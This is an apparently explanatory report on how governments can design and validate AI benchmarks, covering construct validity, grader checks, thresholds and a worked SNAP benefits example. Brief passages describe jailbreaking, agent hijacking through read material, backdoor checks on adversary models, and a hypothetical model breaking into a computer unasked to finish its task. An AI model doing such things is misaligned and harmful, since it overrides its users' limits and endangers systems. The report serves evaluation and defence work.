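# AI Capability Benchmarks and Limitation Assessments for Government: How to Design Evaluations That Agencies Can Rely On

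## What is a capability benchmark, and what do governments use it for?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions in chemistry, programming jobs or mock break-ins to a computer network. The tasks and scoring rule are the same for every system, so people can compare scores between systems and from one year to the next. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track the field. Governments use them to decide which systems to buy, which ones threaten national security, how their own country's models compare with a rival's, and which models a law covers.

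Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request.

### One item, from prompt to score

For example, an agency might want to know how well a model finds flaws in software. That ability is the construct, or what the agency hopes to measure. In one benchmark item, or task, the model receives the source code of a small program that opens image files and must produce a file that crashes the program. The text the model receives is the prompt.

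A language model on its own can only write an answer, so evaluators often add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. With a scaffold, the model can run the image program, read the error message, change its file and try again. A model that works this way is called an agent. It runs in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off so that the model's code can't damage anything outside it.

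After the model submits its file, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. In this example, a few lines of code can open the file with the program and record 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. No such check exists for tasks like summarizing a court judgment, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade the answers against a rubric, a written scale of what a good answer contains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide to automated testing advises evaluators to compare the second model's grades with those of human graders on a sample of answers before trusting it.

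Language models do not give the same answer every time, so evaluators run each item more than once and combine the results. Suppose the model crashes the program in one attempt out of five. Those same five attempts score 0.2 if the rule is to average them, 1 if one success is enough (specialists write this as "pass@5"), and 0 if a majority must succeed. The score for the whole benchmark is usually the average over its items, and there may be hundreds of them.

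An official can learn very little from a score of 35% without a baseline, which is another result on the same items. The model is highly capable if professional security testers with a day for each item score 30%, but not if second-year students score 90%. Random guessing and last year's model can also serve as baselines.

The score also depends on elicitation, which is how hard the evaluators work to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A poor prompt or a small budget can hide an ability that the model has. The hosting company matters too. The International Network warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Most headlines mention only the model, but a benchmark score applies to the model with a particular scaffold, hosting service and computing budget.

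How well a model does on a benchmark's items is evidence about the construct, the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, crashing a few hundred small programs is some evidence that a model can find flaws in a bank's software. Construct validity is the degree to which the results support that kind of conclusion. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems.

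### Other kinds of evaluation

People often use the word "benchmark" for any test of an AI system, and specialists don't agree on its meaning either. The differences between tests matter because each kind is used to answer a different question, and the software-flaw example can illustrate all of them.

The capability benchmark tests whether the model can find the flaw. A limitation assessment examines what a system cannot do, does unreliably or does only under some conditions. In this case, it would cover which kinds of program the model always fails on, how often it fails on the kinds it can sometimes manage, and whether it can handle a programming language that few people use. A failed benchmark item doesn't necessarily show something the model cannot do, because the model may have refused the request, misread the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Someone has to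 examine the failures to find out what caused them.

In a safeguard test, or red-teaming, evaluators act as attackers. They may try to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, which is called jailbreaking, or to turn it against its own user. NIST's AI testing centre built an imitation of Google's Workspace office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to study agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take control of an AI agent through the material it reads. The centre also has an automated system that searches for new attacks and improves them. NIST (2026) reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, so testing against a fixed list of attacks should not replace testing against an actual opponent.

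A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a model that can break into a computer may or may not do so unasked when that would be the quickest way to finish its task. The centre's work on whether models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance Communist Party narratives also measures propensity, since nearly any language model could write such text and the question is how readily it does.

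Human uplift studies compare how well people carry out a task with an AI system and how well others do it with ordinary means, such as an internet search. A model might do well on a biology benchmark and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, or the other way round. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these studies as evaluations in the style of randomised controlled trials, the method used to test drugs. Interviews with 16 practitioners for the paper revealed methodological difficulties at every stage. Official guidance is only beginning to appear. NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 2027.

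Government evaluators mix these kinds of evaluation. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST grouped the centre's evaluations by purpose: general capabilities (software engineering, reasoning and mathematics), national security, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and the security of agents. A single assessment of a Chinese model can include a capability benchmark, a safeguard test and a propensity evaluation.

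### The bodies that do the testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Commerce Department that develops methods of measurement. Its AI testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the same core mission under a new name. By 24 November 2026, NIST's page for the centre was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change probably followed from a late September executive order that,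 according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Recent American documents therefore use "SI" where others use "AI", regardless of how capable a system is.

Under its current remit, as NIST describes it, CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and it looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversary systems. It develops evaluation methods with other departments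 and the intelligence agencies, and works on guidelines and voluntary standards with the rest of NIST. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so its remit covers trade policy as well as measurement. Nothing in the remit allows CAISI to compel a developer to hand over a model.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes research on testing methods. It works closely with the American centre, and NIST lists two joint evaluations, one from before both institutes dropped "Safety" from their names and one from after. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from both because it oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and so has legal duties to enforce. All three governments belong to the International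 Network whose guide appears above, which also includes Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now concentrates on shared methods of measurement.

### Four decisions, and what a wrong score costs

A benchmark score can be too high or too low, and which error is worse depends on the decision being made. The last column of the table gives a judgement about which error is usually worse, but the answer may differ in particular circumstances.

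| Decision | If the score is too high | If the score is too low | Usually worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a system | The agency pays for a tool that makes mistakes in real casework | The agency passes over a better or cheaper tool | Too high |
| Judging a national-security risk | Officials delay a harmless model and prepare for the wrong threat | A dangerous model reaches the public without adequate precautions | Too low |
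| Comparing foreign and domestic models | A rival looks closer than it is, and needless controls or spending follow | A rival's progress goes unnoticed until late | Neither; the gap between the scores matters |
| Applying a legal duty | A developer carries duties that the law did not intend for it | A model that the law should cover escapes it | Too low |

Buying is the most ordinary of the four uses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guideline in January 2026, lists procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. NIST says there that benchmarks cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as many public agencies are. CAISI has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the federal government, to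 support evaluation for the purchasing platform USAi. Buyers should worry more about inflated scores than about scores that are too low, because an agency can reconsider a wrongly rejected tool the next year but may discover that it wrongly accepted one only after the tool has mishandled people's claims. Wrongly rejecting a tool matters more where the existing service is very poor, because waiting also does serious harm.

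CAISI set up and chairs a national-security taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), in which more than ten federal agencies took part as of May 2026, according to NIST. Memoranda with leading developers give CAISI access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff may try to jailbreak them. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In this kind of testing, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Scores that are too low are also the easier mistake to make, because testers who run out of time or ideas for prompts will report less ability than a patient attacker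 would later find. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 asks for only a month of access before a model's release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. False alarms also do harm, since officials who have acted on several of them will be slower to believe the next warning.

In comparisons between countries, such as CAISI's assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, an error that affects both sides equally does little harm because the gap between the scores stays roughly the same. Errors that affect one side more are the harmful ones. For example, if two models are equally capable but the evaluation team has spent a year learning which prompts suit the domestic one, the domestic model will score higher only because the team prompts it better.

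In law, a benchmark score can serve as a threshold or as evidence that a developer has complied with its duties. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including an obligation to evaluate them. The EU's Code of Practice explains how to comply. The International Network notes that the Code requires a developer's evaluations to show internal validity (the result is not an accident of how the test was set up), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain it again). Errors that understate a model's capability are more likely to stand than errors that overstate it, because a company has lawyers and a strong incentive to challenge a score that is too high, while nobody, least of all the developer, has the same incentive to challenge one that is too low.

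The same test result can show that a model is too unreliable for an agency to buy and still useful to an attacker. The model that crashes the image program in one attempt out of five is a poor purchase for an agency that wants to check its own software, because it misses the flaw four times out of five. But an attacker can keep trying, and can see at once when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The International Network accordingly recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. An agency that uses a score from another agency's evaluation needs to know whether the testers were measuring typical performance or assessing risk.

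## What makes a benchmark useful for a government decision?

A benchmark is useful for a government decision when its score is good evidence for the statement the decision depends on. For a benefits office, that statement might be "this model answers claimants' questions at least as well as our phone line does". Specialists call the strength of this evidence "validity". The same score can be good evidence for one statement and poor evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying for what. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", a sentence quoted in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

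### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers get from an ability to a claim about it. They start with a phenomenon (the paper's term for the construct), choose a task to represent it, score the answers with a metric, and use the score to support a claim. In GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. If a model scores 95% and its developer announces that it can reason, a flaw in any of these steps weakens that claim.

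The link between a benchmark score and a decision can fail at the first step if people define what is being measured in different ways. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" have many definitions, and an agency may have a different one in mind from the people who wrote the test items.

A benchmark's task can fail to represent what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME problems does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A task can also require skills that nobody meant to test, such as following a strict answer format.

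An exact-match metric may mark "$1,200 a month" wrong when the answer key has "1200". A score may also be too high because of training contamination, where the model saw the items, or close copies, during training. Models do markedly worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

Even if a benchmark produces a sound score, the claim based on it can be too broad. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to support claims about logical reasoning.

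### How often benchmark authors check

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well researchers maintain these links. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, task, metric and claims. The team based eight recommendations on the results.

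| Recommendation | What it involves | What the 445 papers did |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the test covers and leaves out; measure its parts separately | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether format or instructions affect the score | 21.1% used structured output formats, which can be hard in themselves |
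| Choose representative items | Sample from the whole range of possible items | At least 27% used items partly because they were easy to get; 17.1% did any random sampling |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what changed from the original and why | 42.6% took items from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items back and test for leaks | No figure |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report uncertainty and justify the number of items | 16.0% did so |
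| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the phenomenon or something else | No figure |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain each choice from definition to claim | 53.4% offered some evidence |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline. These gaps matter more to an agency than to a researcher, because most academic benchmarks leave an official to guess how well a model would do the actual work and how it compares with the people who do that work now.

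The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of .524). Small differences between the figures therefore mean little, although only extensive miscoding could turn 16% into a majority. The review also covers only conference papers, so it may miss important tests from companies and specialised fields.

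### Claims about a job and claims about an ability

How much evidence an agency needs depends on what it wants to claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which the evaluator can only infer. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an evaluator can reasonably expect it to answer the textbook questions too. Concluding that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is much less safe, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

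A criterion claim is easiest to support when the agency has directly measured what the claim is about. The agency then needs content validity, meaning that the test items cover the job, and external validity, meaning that the results hold where staff or the public will use the model. An agency that wants to use an exam score to predict how well a model handles casework also needs criterion validity, which is evidence that the score predicts success in casework or agrees with an accepted measure of it.

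Claims about constructs need all of this and further evidence. The benchmark's items should reflect the parts that make up the ability (structural validity). The score should agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score.

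Two reasoning benchmarks can agree without either measuring reasoning, because larger models do better at almost everything. When researchers apply psychologists' statistical methods for finding the abilities behind test scores to language models, the main "ability" they find often turns out to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a large set of public leaderboard results and got better results by including size explicitly and estimating abilities separately from it. An agency comparing two benchmarks should check whether each agrees just as well with a test of something unrelated.

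Most buyers have a specific job in mind, so they need only a criterion claim. Regulators often have to rely on claims about constructs. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, which nobody can measure directly.

### What a GPQA score supports

Salaudeen and colleagues apply their framework to GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. Developers have used high scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning".

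The narrowest claim an agency could draw from a high GPQA score is that the model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score mostly supports this claim because experts wrote the questions and the format resembles real academic tests, though the questions may miss some subfields.

A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, says that supporting this claim would require testing the model on other subjects, such as medicine and engineering, and on open-ended questions. Evaluators could also check whether GPQA scores match results on real graduate exams.

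A high score on GPQA gives little support to the claim that a model has general reasoning ability. The model might do well through specialised knowledge or memory, and the questions do not cover logical puzzles or philosophical arguments. The claim that the model can diagnose patients further assumes that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning.

These ratings are subjective, as the authors say, and they rely on the evidence in the original GPQA paper, so later studies could change them. According to the guide, GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but the longer paper calls this unverified because nobody had made the comparison. It is safer for an agency to treat the claim as unverified.

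### What a public decision adds

*What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines a good benchmark as interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable. Officials need more than that because they have to act by a deadline and may have to defend their actions.

An agency should write down the score that would change its decision before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of a purchase can each interpret a score of 72% to suit their position. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to a bad conclusion if the threshold doesn't reflect the consequences of mistakes. Stanford HAI recommends treating results as inputs to a decision, not as absolutes. An agency can follow this advice and still set a threshold, as long as it can depart from the threshold and has to explain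 why when it does.

A sensible threshold usually comes from a baseline. For a public service, the best baseline is what happens now, including what happens to people who give up before reaching anyone. CAISI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) lists as an open question which baselines suit comparisons with non-AI alternatives and with people who use AI.

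The items also need the right difficulty. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared language models with a program that applies eligibility rules exactly. Every model tested on one simple requirement for British citizenship, the "Life in the UK" rules, scored 100%. On the English-language requirement, all the leading models scored 100%, but the small model GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. Neither set would help an agency choose between leading models, though the English-language set would help it decide whether a cheap model was good enough. Items are useful when a system just above the threshold tends to get them right more often than a system just below it.

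Officials also need to know how far off the score might be because of chance (expressed as a confidence interval), a faulty answer key or an unreliable grader. An error of five points could change the decision if the score is two points above the threshold, but not if it is 30 points above.

An agency needs the result before it makes the decision, and the result must still be current at that point. A rough test that finishes before the agency signs the contract is more useful than an excellent one that finishes a year later. Finally, the score must be hard to influence, because the vendor, the officials who proposed the project and others have a stake in it. The agency can make influence harder by keeping the test items secret and fixing the scoring rule in advance.

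### Can a model answer benefits questions?

Suppose a state office wants to know whether a model can answer questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. The vendor says its model scores highest on the general knowledge tests.

A model that leads general benchmarks can still do poorly on a specific government task. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on a knowledge test that penalises wrong guesses. *Gemini Takes the Lead* also reported state-of-the-art results for it on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. But in the first results from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, published in June 2026, it came tenth of 12 models with 53.8%, while the leader, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1%. This is only one model, and stronger ones had appeared by June. General ability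 probably does help with benefits questions, but an office that bought the February leader because of its general scores would have chosen badly.

A general test usually has one right answer to each question, while the answer to a benefits question depends on where and when the claimant asks. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* uses a single test question: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" All applicants in Texas face asset limits and most in California do not, according to an example from the evaluator Dave Guarino that Willison (2025) quotes in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*. The date can cause mistakes too. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) describes a question about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% of the federal poverty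 level as Oklahoma's income limit for parents in July 2025. That was Iowa's limit, but it also matched two earlier Oklahoma figures, so it is impossible to tell from the answer alone whether the model confused the states or the years.

Claimants also leave out details. Vals AI tested models with and without letting them ask follow-up questions, using another model to play the claimant. Follow-up questions raised scores by about 24.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 4.5 for web search. A test that allows only one reply would therefore fail to measure much of what makes a good adviser.

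#### Writing the questions

An office should start with the questions it receives and the mistakes people make. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California from official data on errors in past cases. According to Better Government Lab's *SNAP scenarios*, the published version of the set, quality-control auditors chose the questions from more than 3,400 candidates, and at least two auditors reviewed every answer. The lab withholds 270 questions in case the public ones end up in training data.

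Some of the questions should differ by a single fact that changes the correct answer. In one of Gosciak and colleagues' examples, an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot. Other questions should differ only in wording, so that the correct answer stays the same. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits to measure whether models were more likely to tell some social groups than others that they qualified.

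A benchmark's questions should be in the claimants' own words. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) pairs formal and plain versions of the same question, and recommends building a real test with community organisations, under informed consent and a privacy review. Wording is a weakness of tests built from official websites. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains about 22,000 questions and answers generated from gov.uk, the British government's website. Its coverage is very wide, but its questions may sound more like the website than like the people who visit it. The benchmark can still expose serious errors. The Open Data Institute, which worked on it, reported that one model told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

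A useful benchmark has enough questions on each subject that matters to the decision. The 230 questions behind Vals AI's published scores include only three on denied applications and six on fraud. An office that wanted help with appeals would learn very little from those scores.

#### Grading the answers

By October 2026 the best score on *Public Benefits Bench* was 76.9%, which is the share of expert-written criteria that the model met. Each question had about seven criteria, so an answer could meet six and still omit the deadline for an appeal. The score is therefore not the share of claimants who would get a correct answer. An office should decide beforehand which omissions could cause someone to lose their benefits, and count those separately.

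The automatic grader also makes errors. Vals AI used Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with human experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 that the experts had passed and passed seven that they had failed, so its pass rate on this small sample was about 6.5 percentage points too low. The sampled answers all came from GPT-5.5, and the grader's errors may differ on other models' answers. The two highest-scoring models in October came from Anthropic, which also makes the grader. A careful buyer would have people regrade some of those two models' answers, although the connection doesn't prove favouritism.

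#### Setting the threshold

Vals AI concluded in June that every model fell short. It didn't give a pass mark or a score for human advisers, even though it noted that callers to state offices often wait more than an hour. An agency therefore can't tell from the results whether a model that meets 68% of the criteria is better or worse than the existing service.

Gosciak and colleagues measured human performance by giving 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 questions each. Those who worked alone got 49% right, compared with 20–25% expected from guessing. This probably understates how well they do at work, because the researchers chose difficult questions and asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools. An office that tests its own staff should let them use the manual.

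The other caseworkers saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at different levels. Accuracy of 53–73% raised the caseworkers' scores by 8 percentage points, 80–93% by 24, and 96–100% by 27. For a tool that supports caseworkers, these results make 80% a reasonable starting point for the threshold, since accuracy of 80–93% produced most of the benefit.

The researchers also tested a real chatbot made by the company Nava. On 89 questions, it scored 85% when it could choose from a list of answers and 76% when it had to write its own. It would pass an 80% threshold only when it had the list. Claimants don't supply a list of possible answers, so 76% is the more relevant result.

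The experiment also gives a reason to include easy questions. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on these questions, reducing the caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds, because most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. The office therefore shouldn't assume that staff will catch the model's mistakes. The threshold should be even higher if claimants will use the model directly.

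Any result will soon be out of date. The best score on *Public Benefits Bench* rose by almost nine points between June and October 2026, and SNAP's rules are going through their largest changes since the 1990s. The office should update the answer key and run the test again whenever the rules or the model change.

### If no test is good enough

Few agencies have the resources to do all this for every decision, and a critic could fairly say that such standards would leave them with no tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that common benchmarks have problems with validity, but evaluations designed case by case rarely scale. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that nobody can design a new evaluation for every claim. They also note that psychologists are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century.

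They recommend keeping the imperfect test and making a narrower claim. Bean and colleagues similarly don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and they ask authors to explain the items they skip. Nava's chatbot correctly answered 76% of a set of written questions about SNAP in California. That result doesn't show that the chatbot understands benefits law or justify a public launch in Texas, but it is enough to justify a trial with caseworkers in California.

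Narrowing the claim works well when the agency can narrow the decision too, but less well when the law makes the decision broad. A regulator that must decide whether a model poses a systemic risk can't limit its answer to how well the model does on multiple-choice biology questions. It has to combine the score with other evidence and state how much of its conclusion rests on judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stronger evidence and independent replication where a mistake could do serious harm. They also recommend publishing the reasons for a decision, and allow an agency to go ahead despite known gaps in the evidence if it has a plan to limit the harm and a date for reviewing the decision. A benefits office could use that option to let caseworkers consult a chatbot about routine reporting rules but not about eligibility. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps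 not use a chatbot for eligibility questions at all.

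## How are recommended tests chosen and validated?

Few agencies build their own tests, so most have to choose among tests that others built for other purposes. NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have both published advice on how to choose. CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. In July, the network of testing institutes completed the best-practice guide mentioned above, which builds on that draft.

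The two documents give similar advice, but they are not independent. NIST said in February that the preliminary consensus in the Network reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft, and the guide repeatedly refers readers to the draft for details. Their agreement shows that ten governments can accept much the same method, but it isn't evidence that separate teams tested the method and found that it works.

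### What the draft covers

The draft contains nine practices in three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The Network still cited it as an initial public draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

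*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when quality is subjective, when the task keeps changing or when a person works alongside the model. A benchmark can easily test whether a model copies the right date from a form, but it is a poor way to find out whether a letter to a bereaved family is tactful or whether caseworkers make better decisions with a chatbot. Much public work is like these last two examples and needs human reviewers, a field trial or an uplift study instead. NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and its November draft extends the guidance to uplift studies.

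NIST's draft concentrates on what models can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the agency to make reliability a separate objective.

The Network's guide is narrower still. It covers only how to use existing tests, not how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. This gap is a problem because agencies increasingly want to buy or assess agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

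### The procedure, step by step

#### Objective and construct

The evaluator first writes down why the test is needed. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency must decide whether to tell hospitals to speed up their software updates, because a new model may be good at finding flaws. "Decide whether to warn hospitals" is a better objective than "assess the model's cyber capabilities", because the agency can ask which result would change its decision. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with few resources start this way. According to UK AISI's summary of the advice, they should establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They can then run light tests and test further only if those find something.

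For a security question, it also helps to have a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability could lead to harm. The hospital agency's theory might be that the model finds a flaw in medical-records software, and criminals turn the flaw into a working attack before hospitals install the repair. The agency can check each step. For example, if the records software is written in a language that the benchmark doesn't include, the agency can learn little about hospitals from the score. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the use of risk models among the questions that the Network had not settled, partly because some evaluations, such as public benchmark scores, do not measure risk at all.

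The evaluator then defines the construct, notes what the definition leaves out and measures its parts separately. The hospital agency might define it as finding an unknown flaw in a program from its source code and producing a file that triggers the flaw. This definition leaves out breaking into a network and avoiding detection. The agency would score the two parts separately because a model may find a flaw but be unable to trigger it, and a combined score would hide which part the model failed.

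#### Survey and inspection

Evaluators next survey public benchmarks. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running evaluations, include many of these. Evaluators in a hurry may settle for whatever the package contains, so they should write down what they expect each candidate benchmark to measure and how that relates to the objective. An agency testing the most advanced models should also discard any saturated benchmark, meaning one on which the leading models all score near the top.

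The International Network then asks evaluators to compare what each benchmark claims to measure with how it was built and checked, and to read the items where possible. Reading even 20 or 30 items can change which benchmark they choose. The hospital agency might discover that half the tasks in a promising benchmark state which part of the program contains the flaw. A high score would then be evidence that the model can trigger a flaw when given its location, but not that it can find one.

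Evaluators should also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, predicts an outcome, or only measures something related, such as knowledge of common programming errors. In the last case, they need evidence from actual uses, threat models and subject experts to support the connection.

#### Difficulty, quality and contamination

The evaluator then checks that the difficulty suits the models being compared. The International Network warns that any human baseline must be statistically robust. Scores from three volunteers are weak evidence of an "expert level".

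A test with more items can detect smaller differences, and evaluators can use a power analysis to calculate beforehand how many they need. Variety also matters, because 500 items from one template provide less evidence than 500 unrelated items. A model that has learned the template's quirks may get nearly all of them right.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of training contamination by keeping questions or answers private, writing new items or disguising old ones. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a disguised item should be harder to connect with the original than to solve. Otherwise, a model may get the answer more easily by recalling the original. Irregular, which designs such evaluations, admits that this is difficult to verify because people often misjudge which tasks are hard for models.

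The remaining checks are practical. The evaluator compares how much staff time and computing each benchmark needs, makes sure it works with all the systems under test, and looks for earlier results that could reveal a mistake in the new ones.

#### Checking the automatic grader

Evaluators should decide deliberately whether to automate grading. The International Network notes that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For example, an agency that wants to know whether advice is clear may end up checking whether it mentions five required facts instead.

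If a language model is the judge, people should also grade a sample of the answers, without seeing the judge's decisions, so that the two sets of grades can be compared. The sample should include answers from all the models being tested. At least two people should grade some of the same answers, because when experts disagree with each other, the judge's disagreement with them is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

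The percentage of grades on which the judge and the experts agree can mislead. If 95% of the answers are wrong, a useless judge that fails every answer will agree with the experts 95% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report separately how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

Evaluators can also correct the final score. One technique that the Network suggests, prediction-powered inference, combines a large number of automatic grades with a small number of human ones. In its simplest form:

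corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

On Vals AI's benefits benchmark, this method would add about 6.5 percentage points to the score of the model whose answers the experts checked. The correction is uncertain because the sample was small, and it adjusts the average score without showing which of the unchecked grades were wrong.

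Answers in specialised subjects are harder to grade. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, reports that existing judge models lack the expertise to grade answers in difficult scientific fields and rely on superficial cues instead. Its own method, which looks up relevant information before grading, agreed with expert annotations better than the alternatives did. This comparison comes from the method's own developer, but the warning about judge models is plausible because a judge model without knowledge of chemistry can only assess whether a chemistry answer sounds right. For the same reason, the sample of human grades needs to come from specialists.

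The owner of a judge model can also withdraw it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil-rights organisation, identified this as a significant operational risk when it tested language models that recommend homes. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the Alliance asks for a documented plan for replacing the judge. If evaluators have kept the models' answers, they can grade them with both the old judge and the new one before switching, to measure how much the change alone moves the scores.

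#### Writing down the protocol

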